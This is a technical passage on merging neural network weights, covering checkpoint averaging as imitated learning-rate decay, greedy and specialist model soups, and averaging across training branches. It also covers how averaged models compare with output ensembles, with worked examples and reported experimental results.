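Later changes count for less in the average because every checkpoint after the first contains the first change, but only the newest contains the last. For example, suppose a parameter is 8, 4 and 2 at three successive checkpoints, and we average them with equal shares. The changes are −4 and −2, and their strengths W are 2/3 and 1/3. The average is 8 − (2/3)·4 − (1/3)·2 = 4.67, as if the learning rate had fallen linearly.

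Averaging checkpoints only approximates real learning-rate decay, because smaller steps would have led to different weights and so to different updates. On the loss θ²/2, gradient descent with a step size of ½ goes from 8 to 4 to 2, and the average of these three checkpoints is 4.67. If the step size is cut to two-thirds of its original value for the first step and one-third for the second, gradient descent goes from 8 to 5.33 to 4.44.

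QAM (quadratic-accurate merging) corrects the shares. It assigns each change a factor (1 − Wⱼ + Wⱼt) and multiplies the factors together. The coefficients of the product are the shares, with the oldest checkpoint first. In the example, (1/3 + 2t/3)(2/3 + t/3) gives shares of 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9, and the average is 4.44, exactly where the decayed run ends. Wang and colleagues prove that no other shares based only on the strengths achieve this for every quadratic loss. They also construct pairs of losses that produce identical checkpoints but different endpoints after decay, so saved checkpoints can't fully determine where decay would have ended.

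Imitating decay accurately doesn't guarantee a better model. The last checkpoint in the example, at 2, has a lower loss than either average.

For six checkpoints, the schemes give these shares in percent:

| Scheme | Oldest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (same as linear decay) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Exponential, β = ½, rescaled to add up to 100 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 25.4 | 50.8 |
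| Cosine decay | 3.4 | 10.0 | 15.9 | 20.7 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| 1 − √ as a decay schedule | 40.8 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| 1 − √ of a checkpoint's age | 3.4 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 16.4 | 23.0 | 38.8 |
| QAM with linear decay | 1.5 | 13.4 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 13.4 | 1.5 |

The label "1 − √" can refer to two different weightings. As a decay schedule, it lowers the strengths quickly at the start, so the oldest checkpoint gets the largest share. When the formula is applied to each checkpoint's age instead, the newest gets the largest share. Anyone who reports a merge should therefore list each checkpoint's share.

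### Results from developers

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 688 billion parameters. The released base model is an average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, weighted by a 1 − √ scheme that favours recent ones. The checkpoints are 25 training steps apart, or about 1.6 billion tokens, so together they span about 8 billion of the 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens. A.X K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. SK Telecom averaged the router's weights as well and found this better than leaving them out of the average.

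The report states that the merged model was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window, but it gives no scores for this claim, so the size of the gain is unknown. The conditions favoured averaging, though. SK Telecom held the learning rate constant at a tenth of its peak in the last stage, so the weights were still moving, and the model could improve only a little in such a short window.

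Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, chose a single checkpoint as their base model, taken from the end of a 1.58-trillion-token stage in which they held the learning rate at a hundredth of its peak. They then lowered the rate to zero over another 0.3 trillion tokens, saw no clear improvement in benchmark scores and discarded the result. Averaging checkpoints has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, so it would probably have helped little at that point either.

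The length of the window may not matter much once training has settled. *CAFE*, a speech recognition system, averages its last seven checkpoints, saved 6,000 steps apart. *CAFE* (2026) reports that averaging five, seven or ten checkpoints gave word error rates between 8.02% and 8.06%. The baseline system was a little more sensitive, and its English error rate rose from 9.85% to 9.99% with the widest window.

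Wang and colleagues provide a more detailed comparison. They merged checkpoints of two public language models, SmolLM3-3B and OpenEuroLLM-Prelude-9B, which had trained at a constant learning rate. For each model they tried three window lengths and three decay schedules on 15 tasks. QAM's results depended heavily on the opponent:

| QAM compared with | Comparisons QAM won |
|---|---|
| Mean score of the checkpoints in the window | 105 of 108 |
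| Latest checkpoint | 219 of 270 |
| Best checkpoint for each task | 147 of 270 |

The top row groups the tasks by ability, so it has fewer comparisons. The bottom row sets a high standard because the best checkpoint can differ from task to task, but a developer can release only one. The comparisons share checkpoints and test questions, so they amount to far fewer than 270 independent experiments.

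Wang and colleagues then compared QAM with WSM, using the same checkpoints and decay schedules. QAM scored lower in 21 of 36 comparisons in the shortest windows, where the typical gap was about 0.35 points. It scored higher in 28 of 36 in the middle windows and 29 of 36 in the longest. The longest window for the 9-billion-parameter model covers 1.56 trillion tokens. In that window, WSM with a linear schedule gives the oldest checkpoint as much weight as the newest, while QAM gives very little weight to either.

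The largest differences, 33 to 36 points, came from mathematics tasks on the 9-billion-parameter model. They overstate QAM's general advantage, because the WSM merges of that model often failed to write and end their answers properly. QAM's exact formula may also not be the best, since on school mathematics problems another set of shares with the same centre and spread scored 0.34 points higher on one model and 0.68 points higher on the other.

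None of these merges requires further training, and computing the shares takes almost no time. The main resource they require is storage. At two bytes per parameter, forty checkpoints of a 9-billion-parameter model take up about 730 gigabytes.

### Averaging weights or taking a vote

A run's checkpoints can be combined by averaging their weights or by letting each checkpoint answer and taking the majority answer. Nishida and colleagues compared the two methods as ways to steady test scores during pretraining. They studied seven models, with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on Japanese, English and code. Scores kept rising and falling from one checkpoint to the next in eight of nine task categories, all except translation. Answers to many individual questions also switched between right and wrong until late in training. The larger models were not reliably steadier than the smaller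 ones.

The researchers combined the most recent 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 checkpoints by averaging their weights or by voting. They could use voting only on multiple-choice tasks, where different checkpoints can give exactly the same answer.

Weight averaging and voting both made the scores steadier, and wider windows generally helped more. Averaging raised the mean score more than voting did, but voting was better at steadying the answers to individual questions. For the 13-billion-parameter model, one averaging setting raised the overall score from 0.477 to 0.483 and lowered its standard deviation over the last fifth of training from 0.006 to 0.004. Nishida and colleagues consider averaging more practical because it takes less compute to run.

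Their theoretical argument explains only part of this. They argue that when checkpoints are close together, the averaged model's score is about equal to the mean of the members' scores, so it varies less over time. That effect alone wouldn't raise the mean score, so the gain has to come from curvature, as it does with the checkpoints at +1 and −1.

Some of the steadiness also comes from the overlap between windows. Two consecutive windows of 20 checkpoints share 19, so the averaged weights move by only a twentieth of the difference between the checkpoint that enters and the one that leaves. A smooth curve within one run therefore doesn't show that a second run would end with the same score.

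Voting can raise accuracy if the checkpoints make different mistakes. If three checkpoints are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Neighbouring checkpoints probably share many mistakes, which limits the benefit. Unlike weight averaging, voting always returns an answer that at least one checkpoint gave.

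### Uniform and greedy soups

Models fine-tuned separately from one base have no common timeline, so a developer can't simply take the latest ones. They may also differ in their training settings, and some may be poor. A uniform soup averages all of them anyway. The greedy soup of Wortsman and colleagues adds models one at a time:

1. Measure every model's accuracy on a validation set, which is data kept out of training, and sort the models from best to worst.
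2. Start with an empty soup.
3. Take the next model on the list and compute the plain average of its weights and those of all the models already in the soup.
4. Measure the accuracy of this average on the same validation set.
5. Keep the new model if the accuracy is at least as high as before. Otherwise reject it.
6. Go back to step 3 until the list is finished, then return the average of the models that are left in the soup.

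The best single model is always included because there is no average yet to compare it with. All included models have equal shares in the average, so each model's share shrinks when another is added.

For example, suppose the loss is θ²/2 and the algorithm selects for low loss instead of high accuracy. Model A is at θ = 1, B at 1.2 and C at −1.5. Their losses are 0.50, 0.72 and 1.13, so the algorithm starts with A, then tries adding B, then C. The average of A and B is 1.1, with a loss of 0.61, so it rejects B. The average of A and C is −0.25, with a loss of 0.031, so it keeps C. Although C has the highest loss of the three, it helps because its error has the opposite sign to A's and cancels most of it.

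The result is good but not optimal. Averaging all three models would give a loss of 0.027, and averaging only B and C would give 0.011. The algorithm finds neither combination because it never retries a rejected model or removes one it has kept.

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, 72 times with random training settings. The greedy soup included 5 of the 72 models and was 0.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than the best single one. It also included 5 of 12 versions of ALIGN, a similar model. For ViT-G, a much larger image model, the soup reached 90.94% on ImageNet, which was a record at the time but only 0.16 points above the best single model. Mean accuracy on five harder or altered image collections rose from 84.68% to 85.02%.

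A greedy soup can leave out models that ended training in a different region of low loss, which can happen with high learning rates. Among models that average well together, variety helps. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between two models' changes from the base model. Wider angles correlated with larger gains by the averaged model over the pair's mean accuracy, and varying the learning rate, the seed or the image augmentation could widen the angle.

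The soup requires no extra training if the developer was going to try many settings anyway. Sorting 72 models takes 72 evaluations, and testing the averages takes 71 more. Wortsman and colleagues also tried learning the proportions by gradient descent, but that method must hold every model in memory at once, which makes it hard to use with large networks.

### Combining specialists

Sorting models by overall accuracy can miss a model that is mediocre on the whole but excellent at one thing. Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2026), in *Souper-Model*, therefore choose members by their scores on separate parts of a benchmark. Their main test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well language models call outside software tools. The method has four steps:

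1. For every pair of categories in the benchmark, calculate how strongly the models' scores in one category correlate with their scores in the other.
2. Find the categories that correlate only weakly with at least one other category, and pick the best model for each of them.
3. Try different shares for these models, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, as well as equal shares.
4. Keep the mixture with the highest mean score over all the categories.

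Models that did well in one kind of multi-turn conversation also did well in the others, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but their basic multi-turn scores barely correlated (0.07) with their scores on requests collected from real users.

| Model | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 78.56% | 72.37% |
| Uniform soup of all candidates | 68.33% | 69.80% |
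| Uniform soup of the chosen models | 78.40% | 74.01% |
| Chosen models with tuned shares | 80.68% | 76.50% |

Most of the improvement over the uniform soup came from leaving out unsuitable models. At the larger size, however, the soup of selected models beat the best single model only when their shares were also tuned. Maiti and colleagues also tried TIES and DARE, two merging methods that discard many of the changes made in fine-tuning before combining the rest. With the 8-billion-parameter models, these merges scored only about 44% on the same benchmark.

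The method tunes the shares on the benchmark whose score it then reports, so the gains probably overstate what a developer would see on new tasks. If shares are set in tenths and each model gets at least one tenth, testing every combination takes 36 benchmark runs for three models and 84 for four.

### Several branches of one run

Huang and colleagues average checkpoints both within and across runs of mid-training, a stage after general pretraining in which a model learns more specialised skills. They copy one pretrained checkpoint and train each copy as a separate branch, varying the data order, the learning rate or other settings. They keep a branch only if its training loss is within 1% of the original run's. They then average the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss within each branch, and average the results across branches.

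Averaging across branches can reduce the loss further than averaging within one branch. Suppose the loss is θ²/2, and one branch alternates between 2 and 0 while another alternates between 0 and −2. Averaging within each branch gives 1 and −1, each with a loss of 0.5. More checkpoints from the same branch won't improve this, because neither branch is centred on the minimum at 0. Averaging the two branches together gives 0, where the loss is also 0.

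The main experiment used a mixture-of-experts language model with 7.9 billion parameters. Each full branch trained on 600 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 25 billion. Huang and colleagues compared branches that divided one training budget between them with branches that each had a full budget:

| What went into the average | Training budget | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Best checkpoints of one run | One | 68.55 |
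| Final checkpoint of each branch | One, shared | 68.43 |
| Best checkpoints of each branch | One, shared | 68.72 |
| Final checkpoint of each branch | One per branch | 68.67 |
| Best checkpoints of each branch | One per branch | 68.96 |

With the same total amount of training, the branches gained 0.17 points over a single run. The 0.41-point gain in the last row required up to three times as much training. Each score comes from the best configuration the researchers tried, so some of these differences may be due to chance. However, the three main methods kept the same order after a further round of identical fine-tuning, scoring 61.11 for the single run, 61.39 for the shared budget and 61.52 for the full budgets.

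In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues compared 12 checkpoints from one run with six from each of two branches, so both methods had the same number to choose from. The two branches together scored higher at every training length they compared, which makes it less likely that the branches did better only because they offered more checkpoints.

Weighting the checkpoints equally worked best, scoring 68.96, while three schemes that gave more weight to higher-ranked checkpoints scored between 68.80 and 68.89. Taking the latest checkpoints of each branch instead of the best ones lowered the score to 68.35, and using all of them gave 68.60. The best score rose from 68.79 with two branches to 69.08 with five, though each added branch helped less than the one before. For any number of branches, the best results came from about 10 to 16 checkpoints in total.

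The budget comparison includes only training tokens. It leaves out storage, the evaluations needed to rank the checkpoints, and the search for a suitable number of branches and members. With gains this small, the extra storage and compute could determine whether the method is worth using.

### What selection protects

On the validation set, a greedy soup is at least as accurate as the best single model, because it starts from that model and rejects any addition that lowers the accuracy. This isn't guaranteed on new data. Even if none of the 71 later candidates changed the true accuracy, random differences would make some of them measure slightly higher. The algorithm would keep those, so the measured accuracy would rise while the true accuracy stayed the same. A fair estimate therefore needs a test set that wasn't used in the selection. Wortsman and colleagues chose their soups on about 2%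 of ImageNet's training images and tested them on the official validation images.

The guarantee also covers only the measure that the algorithm checks. The algorithm adds a candidate that raises accuracy by 0.1 points even if it makes the model refuse far fewer dangerous requests. Maiti and colleagues found side effects of this kind when they selected on tool use. Their 8-billion-parameter soup beat all its members at calling tools, but one member did better on two other tests, scoring 67.8% to the soup's 64.0% on following exact instructions and 30.9% to its 24.7% on long documents.

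A mean score over several skills can also rise while one skill gets worse. When Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a model with 2 billion parameters, the mean score rose from 49.55 with a single run to 50.07 with full branches, but the score for writing code fell from 35.96 to 35.51.

A developer can change the rule to add a candidate only if no score on a chosen list falls. The list might contain accuracy, instruction following and the rate of refusing harmful requests. The soup then can't do worse than the first model on any of these measures, at least on the data used for selection. The stricter rule will reject more candidates, including some that fail only because a score came out low by chance. It also doesn't protect abilities missing from the list.

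### When to keep a single checkpoint

The last checkpoint is usually a better choice than an average if the validation loss is still falling clearly from one checkpoint to the next, or if the training data changed partway through the averaging window. In the second case, the older checkpoints weren't trained on the new data, so including them would undo some of what the model has just learned. Averaging only the checkpoints saved after the change may solve this. If the learning rate has already fallen close to zero, the checkpoints are nearly identical, and averaging them will probably change little.

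With separately fine-tuned models, the greedy algorithm can determine whether to average at all, because it returns the best model alone if adding any other brings no improvement. A uniform soup includes every model regardless, and for the tool-calling models it was about ten points worse than the best member at the larger size.

Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint of a run is risky when scores fluctuate. The overall score of Nishida and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.006 late in training. Among 20 equally good checkpoints whose scores varied randomly by that much, the highest score would be about 0.011 above the mean by chance. A smaller lead is no reason to prefer one checkpoint, though a larger lead is worth retesting on new questions. Wang and colleagues found that the best checkpoint could beat their merge by a wide margin on the Winograd Schema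 Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what pronouns refer to, but single-checkpoint scores on that test also fluctuated a lot.

A single checkpoint also has a practical advantage if its developers have already tested it thoroughly. An average is a new model, and they would have to repeat those tests before releasing it.

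## Comparing the averaged model with its members

An averaged model replaces several networks with one, and the fairest comparison is with the output ensemble of the same networks. The ensemble combines its members' outputs directly to give a joint prediction for each input. If the averaged model's predictions stay close to the ensemble's, little has been lost by averaging.

### The expansion around the mean

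The earlier estimate of the gap between a weight average and an ensemble of two members extends to any number of members. Write each of the k members as θᵢ = θ̄ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the member's deviation from the mean. For a smooth network, a Taylor expansion around the mean gives

f(x, θᵢ) ≈ f(x, θ̄) + gᵀδᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ.

Here g is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters and H is again the matrix of second derivatives, both measured at θ̄. Now average this over the members. The deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the terms with g cancel, however steep the gradient is. Only the curvature term is left:

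[f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θₖ)]/k − f(x, θ̄) ≈ (δ₁ᵀHδ₁ + … + δₖᵀHδₖ)/2k.

Suppose a network has one parameter, θ, and its output is θ². Three members with θ = 1, 2 and 6 have outputs of 1, 4 and 36, so the ensemble's output is their average, 13.67. The averaged model has θ = 3 and an output of 9. The members' deviations from the mean parameter are −2, −1 and 3, and the second derivative is 2, so the formula gives a gap of 2·(4 + 1 + 9)/6 = 4.67, which exactly matches the difference between the two outputs. Moving each member halfway towards the mean reduces the gap to a quarter of its size.

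The gradient terms also cancel for unequal shares if the ensemble uses the same shares as the weight average. They do not cancel when a 75:25 weight average is compared with an ensemble that counts both members equally, so the weight average and the ensemble can differ a lot even when the members are close.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) state the result as a lemma in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Let Δ be the largest distance between any member and the mean. The averaged model's output and loss each equal the ensemble's plus a term of order Δ², so the gap shrinks at least as fast as Δ² as the members get closer to the mean. The lemma doesn't give the size of the gap at any particular distance, so it can't guarantee that the gap is small for a given set of checkpoints. It also assumes smoothness, which ReLU lacks at zero.

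Low curvature can keep the gap small even when the members are far apart, so *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* looks for gradients that stop changing. If two runs split at a checkpoint θₛ and the gradient g of the output stays constant from then on, each finished network's output is f(x, θₛ) plus g times the sum of its own updates. This is linear in the updates, so averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs. If the ensemble is also at least as good as its members, as it usually is, there can be no loss barrier between the two networks.

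In the paper's test, the barrier's disappearance most clearly matched the stabilizing of the output layer's gradients. Pretraining on photos of house numbers lowered the barrier and stabilized the gradients in the hidden and output layers, but it made the batch normalization parameters' gradients change more.

### Averages and ensembles on test data

Ramé and colleagues compared averaged models with ensembles of the same networks on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. They fine-tuned networks on clip art, product pictures and photos, then tested groups of two to nine networks on artistic images, which were not in the training data. The averaged model's accuracy was slightly but consistently higher than the ensemble's.

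They also combined 20 fine-tuned models on each of five image collections, always testing on a kind of image that was missing from the training data:

| Collection | Output ensemble | Weight average |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| VLCS | 78.7% | 79.1% |
| OfficeHome | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| TerraIncognita | 51.0% | 48.9% |
| DomainNet | 47.4% | 46.1% |
| Mean | 67.1% | 66.8% |

The means differ by 0.3 points, but the weight average is 2.1 points behind the ensemble on TerraIncognita. Ramé and colleagues attribute this gap to a few bad runs, which hurt the weight average more than the ensemble. Every member started with the same random values in its final classification layer. When they first trained that layer alone and started every run from the result, the members stayed closer together. The weight average then scored 51.4% on TerraIncognita, and the ensemble 50.8%.

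With extreme training settings, or with a different starting classifier for each run, the averaged model could do worse than its own members. This limits how much variety is useful. The expected squared error of M averaged models is approximately

bias² + variance/M + covariance·(M − 1)/M,

plus a term that grows with the squared distance between the members. Here the variance and covariance refer to the members' predictions. Members that make different mistakes have a lower covariance, but they also tend to lie further apart, which makes the last term larger. The bias stays the same however many members there are. If every member has learned to recognise a digit by its colour, the average will do so too, and Ramé and colleagues found that averaging failed on a test where the link between colour and digit was reversed.

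Wortsman and colleagues also found that whether the soup or the ensemble scores higher depends on the test data. On ImageNet, an ensemble of their fine-tuned CLIP models reached 81.19% and the uniform soup 79.97%. On five altered or harder image collections, the soup reached 51.45% and the ensemble 50.77%. When they combined two models, the higher of the two learning rates predicted the result well. Low rates gave soups and ensembles with similar but mediocre accuracy, moderate rates gave good accuracy for both, and high rates made the soup less accurate than the ensemble.

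### How confidence enters the loss

The expansion above compares outputs, whereas a developer usually cares about loss. For two members mixed in proportions 1 − α and α, Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the gap in loss between the soup and the logit ensemble:

L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ ½α(1 − α)·(β²V − C).

C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the members. V measures how much the members' logits differ on the labels to which the soup assigns high probability. It is the variance of the difference between their logits, with labels drawn from the soup's probabilities, averaged over the inputs. β rescales the logits to correct their confidence.

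If the logits were linear in the parameters, C would equal β²V and the gap would be zero, as expected. C is positive when the loss is bowl-shaped between the members, which favours the soup, and negative when the loss has a hump between them, which favours the ensemble.

V is never negative, so it always favours the ensemble. It is small when the soup is confident, so disagreement between the members matters most on inputs where the soup is not confident. In an example with two labels and β = 1, the members' logits differ by 1 for the first label and by −1 for the second. If the soup gives one label a probability of 0.99, V is 0.04 and contributes 0.005 to the gap at α = ½. If the soup gives each label a probability of 0.5, V is 1 and contributes 0.125.

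Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on models trained with different seeds, learning rates and image augmentations. When they excluded the highest learning rate, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true gaps in loss and error, and usually had the right sign for the loss. The derivation assumes that the logits are close to linear, and the models trained at the highest learning rate had moved too far from the base for this assumption to hold.

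### The average inside each layer

An averaged model could match the ensemble's answers while computing them in some other way. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, therefore looked at the activations inside the network. They define layerwise linear feature connectivity as the condition in which, at every layer and for every mixing proportion α,

c · (activations of the averaged model) = α · (activations of A) + (1 − α) · (activations of B),

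for some positive number c. The averaged model's activations must point in the same direction as the average of the members' activations, but they can be longer or shorter.

To test this, they measured the cosine similarity between the two sides, which is 1 when the directions match. They used networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Each pair of networks had either split from a shared early checkpoint or had their units matched. At α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the similarity was close to 1 in almost every layer. The members' own activations were clearly less similar to each other, so the result wasn't simply due to the members having nearly identical activations. The similarity was much lower for independently trained pairs without matching.

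At the output layer, the property implies that if both members give a label their highest logit, the averaged model chooses that label too, because any weighted average of their logits also ranks it highest. The averaged model can therefore be wrong only where at least one member is wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that if each member errs on at most a share ε of the examples, every mixture errs on at most 2ε. For two members with 5% error, the averaged model's error is at most 10%. This is a weak limit on accuracy, and it doesn't determine which member's label the averaged model chooses when they disagree.

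They prove that two conditions together are enough for relu networks. One is that relu acts as if it were linear on the members' inputs:

relu(αu + (1 − α)v) = α·relu(u) + (1 − α)·relu(v).

The equation holds whenever the two inputs have the same sign or one of them is zero. For example, if a unit receives 4 in one member and 2 in the other, both sides equal 3 at the midpoint. If it receives 4 and −2, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

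Zhou and colleagues call their other condition commutativity, and it concerns the weights. A short calculation shows why the weights matter. Let a and b be the activations that enter a layer in the two members, and let A and B now stand for the layer's weight matrices. At the midpoint, the averaged layer computes

½(A + B) · ½(a + b) = ¼(Aa + Bb + Ab + Ba).

The members compute Aa and Bb, whose mean is ½(Aa + Bb). The averaged layer gives this mean only if the cross terms Ab and Ba satisfy Ab + Ba = Aa + Bb. Matching helps because it makes the two networks' weights and activations more alike. Zhou and colleagues interpret the matching methods of *Git Re-Basin* in this way.

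### Wide networks without matching

The cross terms can also vanish, in which case the averaged model still points in the right direction but its activations shrink. Ito and colleagues found this in very wide, independently trained networks that had not been matched.

The |x| network shows how extra width makes this possible. Each network now has four hidden units but uses only two. The first has input weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and output weights (1, 1, 0, 0). The second has input weights (0, 0, 1, −1) and output weights (0, 0, 1, 1). Their average has input weights (½, −½, ½, −½) and four output weights of ½, so at x = 3 it gives ½·(1.5 + 1.5) = 1.5 instead of 3. With only two units per network, the same kind of average gave zero for every input, but here it gives exactly half of |x|, so doubling the output corrects it.

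Two things make this work. At every hidden unit, at least one network's input is zero, so relu behaves linearly. And each network's output weights are zero on the units that the other one uses, so the cross terms vanish. Ito and colleagues call the second condition reciprocal orthogonality. They prove that for networks without biases the two conditions together imply

fₗ(averaged model) = λˡ·fₗ(A) + (1 − λ)ˡ·fₗ(B),

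where fₗ is the output of layer l and λ is A's share of the weights. Their name for this is layerwise exponentially weighted connectivity.

Ito and colleagues measured both conditions in trained networks and found that both came closer to holding as the width grew. Part of the reason is the number of dimensions. For long random vectors u and v, the cosine similarity between relu(u + v) and relu(u) + relu(v) approaches 0.93. The trained networks exceeded this figure, and Ito and colleagues attribute the difference to sparsity. In a wide network, most units receive inputs close to zero, and the few active ones rarely coincide with those of another network. If each of two networks used 20 out of 1,000 units at random, they would share 0.4 units on average. This small overlap also explains why the averaged networks stayed accurate after the researchers shuffled the units at random.

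Accuracy at the midpoint fell only a little below that of the original networks:

| Network | Data | Width multiplier | Fall without matching | Fall with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward | Handwritten digits | 16 | 0.5 points | None |
| Simple feed-forward | Clothing pictures | 16 | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

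The 1.3-point figure for VGG-11 has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The table shows that matching isn't necessary at these widths, but three merges are too few to show that matching is harmful.

Width alone is not enough either. The main experiments used strong weight decay, a training setting that pulls all the weights towards zero. When Ito and colleagues made the weight decay 30 times weaker, neither condition held in VGG-11 or ResNet-20, and large barriers appeared. Strong weight decay tends to produce low-rank weight matrices, whose outputs vary in only a few directions, leaving other directions free for a second network.

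All the experiments used small images: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and, in an extra test, CIFAR-100. Ito and colleagues chose them because the effect requires very wide networks, usually wider than matching requires. They leave larger models and other kinds of data to future work.

### Lost confidence and temperature correction

Take a network with three layers and no biases or normalization, and average two members that both give logits of (8, 0) for some input. At the midpoint λ = ½, each layer halves the weights once more:

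| Layer | Output of the averaged model |
|---|---|
| 1 | ½ × (sum of the members' outputs) |
| 2 | ¼ × (sum of the members' outputs) |
| 3 | ⅛ × (sum of the members' outputs) |

The members' logits sum to (16, 0), so the averaged model gives (2, 0). It still predicts the first label, but that label's probability falls from 0.9997 to 0.88. An ensemble would keep the logits at (8, 0). With ten layers instead of three, the averaged model would still predict the correct label, but its logits would be about (0.016, 0) and the label's probability 0.504.

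Depth also magnifies any imbalance in the mixing proportions. If A is weighted 60% and B 40%, their logits enter the three-layer average in the ratio 0.6³ to 0.4³. After rescaling, the averaged model behaves like an ensemble in which A has a 77% share. With ten layers, A's share would be 98%.

Temperature correction, the rescaling that Ito and colleagues applied before measuring loss barriers, restores the lost confidence. It multiplies all the logits by one positive number β, the inverse temperature, and leaves the predicted labels unchanged. In the three-layer example, β = 4 turns (2, 0) back into (8, 0). In practice, one tries different values of β on labelled data and keeps the value that gives the lowest loss. The loss barrier of the wide networks came close to zero only with this correction.

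The halving at every layer is a worst case. ResNet-20 and VGG-11 have normalization layers that restore the size of the activations, so these networks lose less confidence than the formula implies.

Lost confidence can change a language model's output. If the model samples each token from its probabilities, a token with a probability of 0.9997 comes out 20 times in a row about 99% of the time. At 0.88, this happens only about 8% of the time. A test that always takes the most probable token would hide this difference.

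### Predicting where a merge interferes

The gradient terms cancel when one compares the averaged model with the whole ensemble, but not with a single member. To a first approximation, a member's outputs therefore change by the gradient times the step from that member to the average. Hidekel and Raviv (2026) use this approximation in *Watch Where You Linearize* to predict, before merging, which of a model's answers will change.

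Researchers fine-tuned CLIP separately on six image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, satellite pictures and textures. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model and the base model. To predict how adding a fraction of task B's vector would change model A, they computed the derivative of A's outputs in the direction of that vector on 256 unlabelled images. This takes a single calculation and doesn't require building the merged network.

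With 20% of the other task's vector added, the predicted accuracy was off by 0.13 percentage points on average, compared with 0.26 points when assuming no change. The method found 82% of the examples whose predicted label changed, and 79% of the examples it flagged did change. Only about 1% of all cases changed. With 40% of the vector added, the method found 75% of the changed examples, and 68% of its flags were correct.

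The derivative has to be taken at the model that receives the update. When it was taken at the base model instead, the predicted changes were almost unrelated in direction to the real ones (a mean cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.95 when it was taken at the model being updated). The θ² network shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model is at θ = 0 and fine-tuning produces members at 2 and 4, whose average is 3. Moving from 2 to 3 increases the output by 5, from 4 to 9. The derivative at 2 is 4, which predicts an increase of 4, whereas the derivative at 0 is 0, which predicts no change.

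A complete merge moves the weights further, so one derivative is too crude an approximation. For five merging methods, it gave predicted accuracies that were off by 3.5 to 11.8 points. Using two derivatives, taken a quarter and three quarters of the way along the path, reduced the error to between 1.1 and 3.2 points. In the θ² example, the derivatives at θ = 2.25 and θ = 2.75 are 4.5 and 5.5, and their mean, 5, is the exact increase.

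Running a single averaged model on a test set is still the more reliable way to learn what it does, but predicting the result saves time when a developer has many candidates to compare. After an initial set-up, Hidekel and Raviv could score a candidate in 1.3 milliseconds, compared with 1.56 seconds for building and running it, and the two methods ranked candidates about equally well.

The method doesn't yet work for generated text. In a pilot with adapters for Pythia-410M, a small language model, the method's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the change in loss when the model received the correct preceding text at every step. When the model had to continue from its own output, the correlation between the predictions and which answers got worse was 0.02. One likely reason is that changing a single token alters everything the model writes after it. The pilot covered only one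 set of adapters, and Hidekel and Raviv make no claim about generation.

### Checking agreement example by example

How often two equally accurate models agree depends on how far their errors overlap. If both are right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, their agreement can range from 60% to 100%:

| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
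| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% |
| Never shared | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |

With more than two possible answers, agreement can be even lower, because both models can be wrong but give different answers. Ramé and colleagues measure variety among members by dividing the number of examples that only one of two models gets wrong by the number that both get wrong. This ratio is 0 in the top row and 8 in the middle row.

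For Wortsman and colleagues' largest image model, the greedy soup and a greedily chosen ensemble were 0.01 percentage points apart on ImageNet, but the soup's mean score on five altered or harder image collections was 0.69 points higher. The two procedures may have picked different members, so the difference may not be due to averaging alone. It does show that models with nearly identical scores on one test can behave differently on another.

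Checking agreement takes one run of each model on the same inputs:

1. Save the logits of the averaged model and of every member for each input.
2. Average the members' logits, with the same shares as in the weight average, to get the ensemble.
3. Count how often the averaged model gives the same answer as the ensemble and as each member.
4. Count how often the members give the same answer as each other.
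5. List the inputs on which all the members agree but the averaged model answers differently.

Suppose an averaged model agrees with each of its members on 86% of the inputs. If the members agree with each other on 85%, the averaged model is as typical as any member. If they agree with each other on 98%, it is an outlier.

The inputs in step 5 are worth examining individually. When all the members choose the same label, their ensemble chooses it too, so each of these cases comes from averaging the weights. They can be too rare to change the accuracy, particularly if the averaged model corrects as many of the members' shared errors as it makes new ones.

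### Calibration and subgroups

Two models can give the same labels with different confidence, as the drop from 0.9997 to 0.88 shows. A calibration check groups the averaged model's answers by confidence and compares each group's mean confidence with its accuracy. If answers with about 88% confidence are right 99% of the time, the model is underconfident. The ensemble and the members need the same check, because the members may have been badly calibrated before the merge.

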